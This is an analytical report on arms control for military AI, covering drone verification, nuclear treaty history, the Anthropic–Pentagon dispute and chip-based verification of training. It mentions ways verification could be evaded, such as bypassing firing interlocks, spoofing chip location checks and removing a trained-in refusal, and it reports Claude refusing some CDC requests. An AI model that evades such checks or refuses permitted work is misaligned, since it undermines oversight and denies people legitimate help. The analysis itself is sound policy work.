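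Researchers have tested a related technique, in which the owner of an AI model proves mathematically that it produced a particular output. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a 2024 result in which proving one run of Llama-13B, a language model, took 803 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip. A drone's image-recognition model would probably be much smaller, and the military could prepare the proof after the flight. But the proof would cover only the runs the military chose to submit, so a second program could have chosen the target.

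### Locks on the weapon

An interlock is a physical part that prevents a weapon from firing until it receives the right signal. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the operator and commander carry physical keys without which the weapon would not work. In a stricter version, a sealed chip in a drone's firing circuit would let current through only after receiving a coded signal from a key. Lamberth and Scharre describe the option of storing the approved program in read-only memory or building it into a special chip so that nobody can replace it with an update.

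A technician could bypass a lock on the firing circuit with a wire. Inspectors would find the broken seal on their next visit, but a state preparing for war may not plan to let them back in. A military could also cheat by leaving the key in the console and having a computer send the firing signal.

Few militaries would accept permanent software. If an enemy found a way to fool the drone, its owner could not correct the fault without replacing the chips in the whole fleet.

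Devices that alert inspectors whenever the software changes would leave the owner free to update it. But Lamberth and Scharre warn that an innocent update just before a conflict could trigger an alert and convince the other side that its rival was cheating.

More ambitious designs would use chips that check or enforce rules about the computing they do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers putting such chips in military systems but describes the idea as "still quite speculative". One open question is whether arms control promises can become rules that a machine can check. The rule "a person must choose the target" is easy to write in legal language, but an engineer would have to define that choice as a pattern of signals. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), raises the problem of showing that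 the chip is really part of the weapon's control system, since a drone could carry a chip that works correctly but controls nothing.

### Limits on what others can see

Governments could also limit something visible instead of the software. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of swarms of small drones that hunt people. Since nobody can verify a ban on only the autonomous drones, states could ban all small armed drones. Cold War treaties took the same approach when they limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads.

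A ban on all armed drones would also deprive armies of the remotely piloted ones they now depend on. It would be easy to evade, because a state could keep thousands of unarmed drones for surveying or delivery and attach explosives when a war began.

A limit could tie the number of drones to the number of operators. If a navy has ten control stations and each can steer two drones, people could plausibly control a fleet of twenty but not one of 400. The navy could get around this limit by hiding drones or by declaring more stations than it has trained crews for, since a station may be little more than a tablet computer and an antenna.

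Monitoring radio links would miss some autonomous weapons and wrongly flag some drones under human control. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons can work without a constant link to an operator. An agreement could therefore require every armed drone to stay in radio contact, and a rival could listen for the signal. But a drone can keep transmitting while it chooses its own targets, and encryption hides whether anyone is sending it orders. Some remotely piloted drones in Ukraine also use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, so a rival would detect no signal even though a person is flying them.

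### What nuclear verification took

The United States and the Soviet Union took many years to accept close inspection of their nuclear forces. They relied on satellites to verify their first limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, because the Soviets feared that inspectors would spy. Inspections came 15 years later, with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.

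The INF talks also show how negotiators can limit the secrets that inspections reveal. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. In the second round they proposed a sensor at one factory's exit that would detect a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

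The final arrangements were still intrusive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes teams of 30 foreign monitors who lived beside missile plants, watched the perimeter and checked large objects leaving the site, with an X-ray scanner if necessary. The INF Treaty and two later treaties also allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took even longer to get the access it needed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, its inspectors mainly checked sites that governments had declared, and they missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Governments negotiated stronger rules only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. These rules came into use in the late 1990s and let inspectors investigate suspicious sites that a government had not declared. Many states have still not accepted the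 rules. The agency's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022.

Baker finds that the strongest version of each nuclear verification system has had no known major failure, and that each grew out of a weaker one. This record is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have tried to cheat under the strongest systems. His optimism about AI concerns the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could locate and count. The computers in drones are far too small and common for inspectors to track this way.

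Nuclear inspectors can also check a state's claims by measuring radiation. Uranium emits it, and inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell some missiles apart by their neutron emissions. A drone in autonomous mode has no comparable physical signature.

A detailed declaration can expose a lie, and this modest lesson also applies to drones. In Baker's example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A state that declares its drones, control stations and trained operators gives its rivals similar details to check against other evidence.

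### What governments can check now

Governments cannot verify that a drone is unable to attack by itself, though they can already check how many drones are at a declared base, how large they are and what weapons they carry. They can also measure how close an uncrewed boat comes to a frigate, and use ordinary software to check whether anyone has changed a file since its owner sealed it.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let states prove that they follow rules on AI without exposing their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is also cautiously optimistic, but doubts that companies working alone would protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. For weapons, somebody would also have to show that the tools still work after a hostile owner has had months alone with the hardware.

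Altmann suggests that, even without a treaty, armed forces could voluntarily seal records of their drone attacks and give the hashes to an intermediary that both sides trust. Finding one might be difficult, given that the CIA used the inspections in Iraq for espionage, but the intermediary would hold only the hashes, which are useless to a spy. If a rival later claimed that a drone had chosen its own target, the owner could release the record, and the intermediary could confirm that it was the one sealed at the time.

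## When can arms control for military AI succeed?

Some limits on weapons have lasted for generations without inspectors. For example, armies have mostly obeyed an 1899 ban on bullets that expand inside the body. Other limits collapsed within weeks of a war starting. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, tried to explain the difference and applied their answer to AI.

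They list 44 attempts at arms control, from Hindu texts more than 2,000 years old that forbade poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used, even if some states cheated or the restraint later ended. By this standard, six attempts failed and three were short-lived. The outcomes of three more are unknown because no record shows whether anyone obeyed. The other 32 worked at least partly or for a time.

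Whether an agreement was legally binding seems to have made little or no difference to its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars. Yet Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonets during the First World War without any agreement, after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed soldiers who carried them.

### Wanting a limit, and being able to keep it

Scharre and Lamberth sort the causes of success into two groups. The first, desirability, is whether states want the limit. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians, and the danger that the weapon will start an arms race or upset the political order. Military value matters most. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, probably because it let a peasant kill a knight, but rulers kept buying crossbows because they were effective.

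The second group, feasibility, covers whether states can keep to a limit they want. It has four parts:

- The line between permitted and forbidden conduct should be clear. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule allowing gas against some targets.
- Armed forces must be able to comply without putting themselves in serious danger.
- Each state needs some assurance that the others comply, whether from inspectors, from satellites or from what its own soldiers see.
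- The fewer states whose consent is necessary, the better. This means the states that can make or use the weapon, so a treaty with 150 members may still lack the three that matter.

In wartime, a government observes arms control limits mainly because its enemy could respond in kind to a violation. The enemy can threaten this only if it would notice the violation.

Some of the study's 44 entries overlap, so the share of successes means little. Nobody has put weapons on the moon, but few governments had much reason to, and the study cannot show what they would have done without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth judged each weapon's value and horror already knowing the outcome. They admit it is not obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him, yet they explain the ban partly by the horror of the injury. If scholars can adjust a factor after the event, it will fit almost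 any outcome. The factors are therefore more useful for spotting what could go wrong with a proposal than for predicting its success.

### Gas, submarines, lasers and mines

In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry it towards French and British lines. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles, though it had already fired gas shells twice without success. The loophole mattered less than uncertainty about what gas could do. Both sides wanted to break the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would find a way first.

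By 1918 both sides knew that gas would not win the war. It had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and caused few deaths among troops with protective gear. A 1925 treaty banned its use again. In the Second World War all the major powers had stocks of gas but hardly used it in battle. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty helped but that fear of retaliation was decisive, because gas would have made the war worse for both sides without helping either to win. Japan did use gas against China, which had none to retaliate with.

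The submarine rules of the 1930s failed for a different reason. Under agreements of 1930 and 1936, a submarine had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and get the crew to safety. But a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its main protection, and the merchant ship could ram it, fire on it or radio its position to a warship. Submarines also had no room for rescued sailors. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules, but Germany began making exceptions within weeks. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

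Obeying these rules meant giving up what made submarines useful. That was the problem, rather than assurance, since sailors could see a breach. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked better, but that seems doubtful because France and others rejected one when Britain proposed it at the Washington conference of 1921–22.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers required much less of armed forces. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still dazzle an enemy temporarily. It defines the weapon by its purpose instead of by technical details such as power, which new inventions might have made obsolete. The protocol has held without inspectors to enforce it, but armed forces gave up very little by accepting it.

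Anti-personnel mines are the nearest thing to an experiment, because states tried two kinds of limit on them. A 1980 protocol allowed the mines but restricted where armies could put them, for example by requiring signs or fences around some minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. A 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines altogether, and states had removed or destroyed over 53 million by 2022. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that complete bans usually work better than rules about use. Even this ban has exceptions, but its drafters wrote them into the definition of an anti-personnel mine, which excludes mines that vehicles set off.

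The comparison is imperfect. Governments that joined the 1997 treaty had chosen to give up mines, and many no longer needed them. Russia stayed out and has used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. But the study deserves credit for warning in 2022 that Russia's neighbours might regret giving up a useful weapon. Three years later, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

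### How nuclear restraint grew

*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) draws three lessons from nuclear weapons. One is that norms, once institutions support them, can slow the spread of a weapon. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, and today nine have them. But Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of that success to the difficulty of building a bomb. A country can start developing military AI with a free model and ordinary computers.

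Organised groups of experts can also get arms control started. In the 1960s, American scientists argued that missile defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. They put the argument to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit such defences. The same approach might work for AI, though persuading even two governments took years.

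The last lesson is a warning about "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that happen in complex, tightly connected systems however careful people are. Maas expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to them. If he is right, a promise of human control is not enough to prevent them, because a person in full control of a weapon may still act on a false warning.

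Nuclear restraint also grew out of earlier agreements. Scharre and Lamberth think each successful treaty probably made the next one more likely. They add that diplomacy takes patience. The leading military powers met to discuss arms control in 17 different years between 1874 and 1938, with modest results.

### What 128 agreements show

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, September 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels by how compliance is checked. At the top level, an independent body verifies what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only consult each other about concerns. The bottom level has no oversight and includes nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

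They also find that strong agreements have become rare. The number of new agreements with independent verification fell from 17 in the 1990s to none in the 2000s, then rose to two in the 2010s. They think such agreements need rivals who are vulnerable to each other and also trust each other a little.

The totals depend heavily on definitions. Baker counts just over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in more than 50 years, and only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War. Wan and colleagues count more than that in a single decade, so they must be using a broader definition. They also list the US-Soviet arms limitation talks of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although each side used its own satellites to check that the other was keeping to the agreed limits.

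More importantly, their data measure oversight rather than success, and an agreement with no oversight can work well, as the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers have. Weak oversight is a bigger problem for military AI because rivals cannot easily detect violations themselves.

Wan and colleagues recommend negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons the way the cluster munitions treaty was negotiated. In those talks, governments that wanted a ban agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and brought in campaign groups. Wan and colleagues concede that the new treaty would not bind the largest military powers at first, and that Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions, but they hope its standard would spread. They also want governments to act before armed forces depend on autonomous weapons, which fits Scharre and Lamberth's point that states more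 easily give up a weapon they do not yet rely on.

### Five proposals

The table rates five proposals for AI using Scharre and Lamberth's factors. Scharre and Lamberth do not score particular AI proposals themselves, and the ratings here are rough judgements.

| Proposal | Do the main powers want it? | Is the line clear? | Could forces comply in war? | Whose consent is necessary? | Could a rival see a breach? | Prospects |
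|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI authority to launch nuclear weapons | Mostly | Fairly | Yes | Nine states | No | Good for a promise, poor for a verified treaty |
| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | No | Fairly | At a growing cost | Dozens of states | Rarely | Poor among the main powers, fair among others |
| No automatic cyber retaliation | Perhaps | No | Probably | A few states at first | Rarely | Fair as a national rule, poor as an agreement |
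| Rules for uncrewed patrols | Divided | Yes | Doubtful | Two rivals at a time | Yes | Good in peacetime if both rivals want them |
| Limits on decision-support systems | No | No | At a high cost | Dozens of states | No | Poor |

The nuclear proposal rates well because states would give up little by accepting it. Few leaders want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the possible harm is enormous. Only nine governments need to agree. Nobody could inspect the software, but a government would gain little by cheating. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, which might want a machine that could retaliate without them. The line between human and machine control is also less clear before the decision, when software may warn of an attack or recommend a response.

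A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has strong moral support and would draw a line that soldiers could understand. Like the mine treaty, it would still allow weapons that attack only vehicles, even with people inside. But jamming in Ukraine has made autonomous weapons that target people more valuable, because a drone that chooses its own target keeps working when it loses contact with its operator. Many countries can build them, and an enemy may not be able to tell whether a person chose the target. Fear of retaliation, which restrained the use of gas, would be much weaker. The ban could still spread among states that do not expect to need these weapons.

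Automatic cyber retaliation means a program strikes back at a suspected attacker without a human order. Governments lose little by forbidding it, since they often need months to find out who attacked them and seldom have to retaliate within seconds. But retaliation is hard to distinguish from defense. A program that blocks an intruder is plainly defensive, while one that disables the intruder's server could be doing either. A rival would see the damage without knowing whether a person had ordered it.

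Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, proposes that states make a narrower promise not to launch any cyber operations against each other's nuclear forces or command systems. This promise is clearer because it covers every operation against those targets, whether or not a person ordered it. She accepts that it would be hard to verify, and she would deter violations by threatening to respond in kind. That remedy is awkward because carrying out the threat would mean attacking a rival's nuclear command system, which the promise is meant to prevent.

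Rules for uncrewed patrols do best on assurance, because each navy can see how the other's boats behave. Two navies can also agree on them without waiting for anyone else. Scharre and Lamberth warn that a software update could change the boats' behaviour quickly, though the other navy would notice at the next encounter. The rules are weakest on desirability, because China may prefer American patrols to remain risky. They might not hold during a war, but their main purpose is to prevent one from starting by accident.

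Limits on decision-support systems are the least likely to succeed. If a treaty required an officer to spend ten minutes on each recommended target, reviewing 300 targets a day would take 50 hours. The headquarters would need at least seven officers working eight-hour shifts, or would have to strike fewer targets. Like the submarine rules, the limit would remove much of what makes the system useful, and the enemy could not see whether anyone was obeying it. The term "decision-support" is also broad enough that it could cover a spreadsheet. Individual militaries can still set minimum review times, and may want to if mistakes waste missiles or kill civilians, but they are unlikely to trust a rival's promise to do the same.

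### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, though Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that President Putin offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement, and that President Trump declined. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Ten months after the treaty expired, there were still no negotiations.

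The United States wants China included, which makes limits harder to agree on. Suppose every nuclear power wants as many warheads as its possible enemies have combined. Two rivals can both stop at 1,000. With three, if two have 1,000 each, the third wants 2,000, and then each of the others wants 3,000. No number above zero satisfies all three. Real governments don't calculate this crudely, since a country can deter an attack with fewer weapons than its enemy has. But concerns about third countries have already helped to end agreements between two. The United States left a treaty on missile defences because it worried about North Korea and Iran, and Russia complained that the INF Treaty did not restrict China.

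Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the statement gave no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This is hopeful, but it is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since Trump said the same day that China had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons.

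In November 2026 Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that cooperation might be easier on AI's role in nuclear matters than on other AI or nuclear questions. It doubts that governments can adapt Cold War arms control to three nuclear peers, but it thinks diplomats could use the real concern about AI. It argues that an agreement made now would stay relevant for years even though AI changes fast, because militaries absorb new technology slowly. It also argues that private development need not rule out an agreement, because companies' standards and testing methods are partly public and therefore easier to cite in one than a secret weapons programme.

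The argument is plausible for the launch decision, where states give up little, but the record since 2024 is less encouraging. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of that decision, but the next REAIM text dropped the promise, and no nuclear-armed state voted for the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Perry World House points out that governments find it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches missiles by itself, and that AI's military consequences depend on how organisations use it. An agreement limited to the launch decision would therefore leave out much of the danger, such as an early-warning crew that trusts its software too much. Perry World House's answer on speed also depends on armed forces staying slow to adopt AI, while the Pentagon is removing rules to adopt it faster.

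### Limits on what nobody wants

Sceptics can use Scharre and Lamberth's findings to argue against arms control. Most successful bans concern weapons that were not very useful. States gave up glass bullets, weapons on the moon and permanently blinding lasers, but kept submarines, bombers and nuclear weapons. Many generals expect AI to change war, so they will accept limits only on uses they did not want anyway. On this view, a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons is easy to agree on because it would not change what states do.

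States have sometimes limited weapons despite their military value. Fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas, even though gas had some military value because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks. The great powers also limited battleships for 14 years between the world wars, and later nuclear missiles, although both were among their most valuable weapons. But soldiers notice a gas attack, and governments can count ships and missile silos. A government usually cannot tell whether its enemy's software chose a target, so these precedents are of little help in controlling autonomous weapons or decision support.

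*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* favours arms control but accepts some of the sceptics' arguments. It argues that governments are still working out what they want from AI, so now may not be the time for formal limits, and confidence-building measures could come first. This conflicts with the advice from Uppsala to act before armies depend on the technology. Governments that act early may set limits in the wrong place, as they did with gas in 1899, but if they wait, they may find that nobody will give the weapon up.

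Sceptics are probably right that arms control will fail for valuable weapons, at least while verification is so weak. They are less persuasive about agreements to prevent accidents. Two navies, for example, lose almost nothing by keeping their uncrewed boats away from each other's ships, and neither wants a steering fault to start a war.

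## Do these norms fit general-purpose AI models?

An uncrewed patrol boat has a known job, so a navy can specify that job and test how well the boat does it. Companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for customers of every kind, with no fixed job, and often replace them with newer ones. The same model can draft an order for spare parts or compare two satellite photographs of a naval base.

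Existing norms for military AI are written for systems with specific uses. The Political Declaration calls for "explicit, well-defined uses", and the REAIM summit's 2026 text calls on states to use each system only for the purposes they have tested it for.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose a navy installs one language model on its own servers. Supply officers ask it which parts the boats will need next month, while intelligence officers ask it to read reports and photographs and propose targets.

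| Duty in existing norms | Can the navy meet it? |
|---|---|
| Define the system's uses | For each office, but not for the model, which will attempt almost any request |
| Test the system within those uses | Only on a sample of requests, and again for every new model |
| Let defence staff audit its data and design | Not as written, unless the company opens its records |
| Have senior officials review high-consequence uses | Yes, if the navy treats target analysis as a separate system |
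| Train the users | Yes, with a different course for each office |
| Be able to switch the system off | Yes, because it runs on the navy's servers |

Defining a model's intended use on paper does not stop a navy supply officer from pasting in a list of buildings and asking which to strike first. The model may well answer, even if the navy has tested the supply office's version only on questions about spare parts.

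Testing the target analysis is hard too. Suppose the navy gives the model 1,000 target problems with known answers and it makes no serious mistakes. By a common statistical rule, the navy can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 in 1,000. If the model proposes 300 targets a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost one serious mistake a day. The estimate holds only if the test problems resemble those of a real war. A thousand perfect parts forecasts would not show that the target analysis is any more reliable, and the navy has to repeat the tests when the company supplies a new model.

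Auditing is even harder, because a navy with all the training data still could not trace why the model chose a particular building. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a May 2026 court hearing on the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's model.

The duties fit better if they apply to each application instead of to the model. An application is the model together with its instructions, the files it can open and the people who use it. The navy could block the supply office's version from opening intelligence files and require a senior review before anyone connects the model to target data. This works less well for agents, because an agent with a broad task and access to many files may do something nobody listed as a use.

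### How frontier models entered American defence work

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

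Other suppliers followed in May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) names SpaceX and OpenAI among the eight.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, tells agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to buy them from several suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors.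 Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects these policies to become contract terms.

The rule on changes could help with testing, because a government that must approve every change knows when to test again. But NSPM-11 also calls for the most advanced models to reach users "without delay", which leaves less time for the tests. It sets a 120-day deadline for standard testing methods, though officials may decide not to publish them.

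Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, considers the memorandum more cautious than earlier Trump policy because it requires rigorous testing and forbids unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. For other countries, it matters more that the memorandum makes them no promises. The Fudan analysis notes that the Biden administration put more weight on international norms and on testing by civilian bodies, while the new memorandum relies on contracts and the chain of command.

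### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's terms of use for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written with AI-enabled surveillance in mind.

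On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to serve. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. US Central Command used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the next day.

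The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. It cited as evidence an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports link the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon before the break that his company did not object to that use of Claude.

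Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | District court, Northern California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Law | A provision of 2010 on defence suppliers | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
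| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation illegal | Designation stands |

The two courts also viewed updates differently. The district court found that Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down a model the Pentagon already has. An update requires replacing the old model with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Both descriptions can be true, because the model stays the same between deliveries but each new version may behave differently.

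On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

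### Can terms of use work as an arms-control norm?

Supporters of company limits can point out that the supplier often knows best where its model fails. A ban on autonomous warfare names a forbidden use, whereas most of the Political Declaration asks only for what is "appropriate". A company can write such a ban into a contract without waiting for Russia or China to agree, and courts can enforce the contract but not the Declaration. If every leading company insisted on the same ban, a military that wanted a model for autonomous warfare would have to build its own or use a freely downloadable one.

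The main objection is that an elected government should decide how its forces fight, within the law. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Another objection is that a crew under missile attack could not wait for a supplier's permission. A Pentagon official says that Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon telephone the company whenever it needed an exception. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude also refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem, and a similar refusal in combat could lead to deaths.

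Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon could not have caused such a refusal, because they existed only in the contract. The company could not see or block the Pentagon's requests. This lack of access answers the worry about sabotage but makes the terms weak as arms control, because a supplier that cannot see a violation would have to learn of it from a whistleblower or a newspaper. A Chinese commander would know even less about whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms.

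The Pentagon can also switch suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic, and since January Pentagon policy has required every new AI contract to allow "any lawful use". If the appeals ruling stands, other companies will have good reason not to try what Anthropic did. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the uncertainty for contractors.

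Even full compliance would have left a large gap. In Amodei's account of the Iran strikes, the ban on autonomous warfare did not apply as long as a human made the final decision.

A company's terms of use can delay a military use of its model or make a government defend that use in public, but they cannot reassure a rival government. One company's refusal also has little effect while other companies are willing to sell.

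### Chips, data centres and whistleblowers

Some researchers would place limits earlier, when a company trains the model, because inspectors could find the thousands of chips that training requires. Governments could agree, for example, that nobody may train a model above a certain size until it has passed safety tests. Inspectors would then have to check that known data centres do only what their owners declare, and that no hidden ones exist.

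*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. Inspectors could therefore start by following new chips from the factory to the data centre, which would go much further than the customer checks in US export rules.

Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company, but located only 15 per cent in specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites, and a government with spies and access to sales records could do better. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks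 do, as training methods improve and a dangerous model needs fewer chips.

Inspectors could check a declared data centre for banned training runs by accounting for how its chips were used. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 7 million of those hours, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a banned training run that needs 5 million. To confirm the declared work, they could repeat a sample of it on computers that both governments trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say such shared computers would be hard to achieve.

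A chip could also help verify its own location. One proposal would have it reply to coded signals from several servers. If a server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending its signal, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometres from that server, because no signal travels faster than light. But somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from somewhere else.

| Method | How it works | Readiness |
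|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible now, if the host lets them in |
| Chip tracking | Inspectors follow new chips from the factory | Feasible with the makers' cooperation, but many older chips are untraced |
| On-chip mechanisms | Chips report their location or record their work | Needs better security against tampering |
| Devices attached to chips | A device compares the chips' data traffic or power use with the declared work | One design in under two years, most others later |
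| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff report violations or answer inspectors' questions | Ready soonest, but of uncertain value |

The estimate of under two years dates from November 2024 and assumed that someone would do the work. In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still found that many of these technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. It concluded that states could eventually have six largely independent checks, but that the chip-based ones could probably be evaded until research advanced. Whistleblowers need no new technology, but a state can choose loyal staff and punish those who talk. Using several methods together makes sense, since an engineer may report cheating that a state has hidden from a power meter.

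### After the training ends

Very little of this would apply to a navy that already has a trained model. The 2025 study deliberately covers only activities that use thousands of chips for months. A headquarters that asks a model about 300 targets a day might need only a single rack of chips, which satellites would not detect.

Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring the use of a trained model is difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy. Their best suggestion is to keep the model's weights locked inside one data centre and monitor that building closely. A company might accept this, but a military wants copies on its own classified networks. Letting foreign inspectors into those networks would expose the same secrets that lead states to refuse weapons inspections. Even if inspectors knew which model had run, they would not know whether an officer had read its answer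 before approving a strike.

One of their ideas is for developers to train a model to follow principles that states have agreed, such as refusing to help violate an international agreement, so that the limits stay with the model wherever it is used. They think this is probably feasible for current models after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. A military that holds the model's weights could remove the refusal with further training. Under NSPM-11, a supplier could hardly add such a refusal to a Pentagon system without the government's approval, so the state would first have to want the limit.

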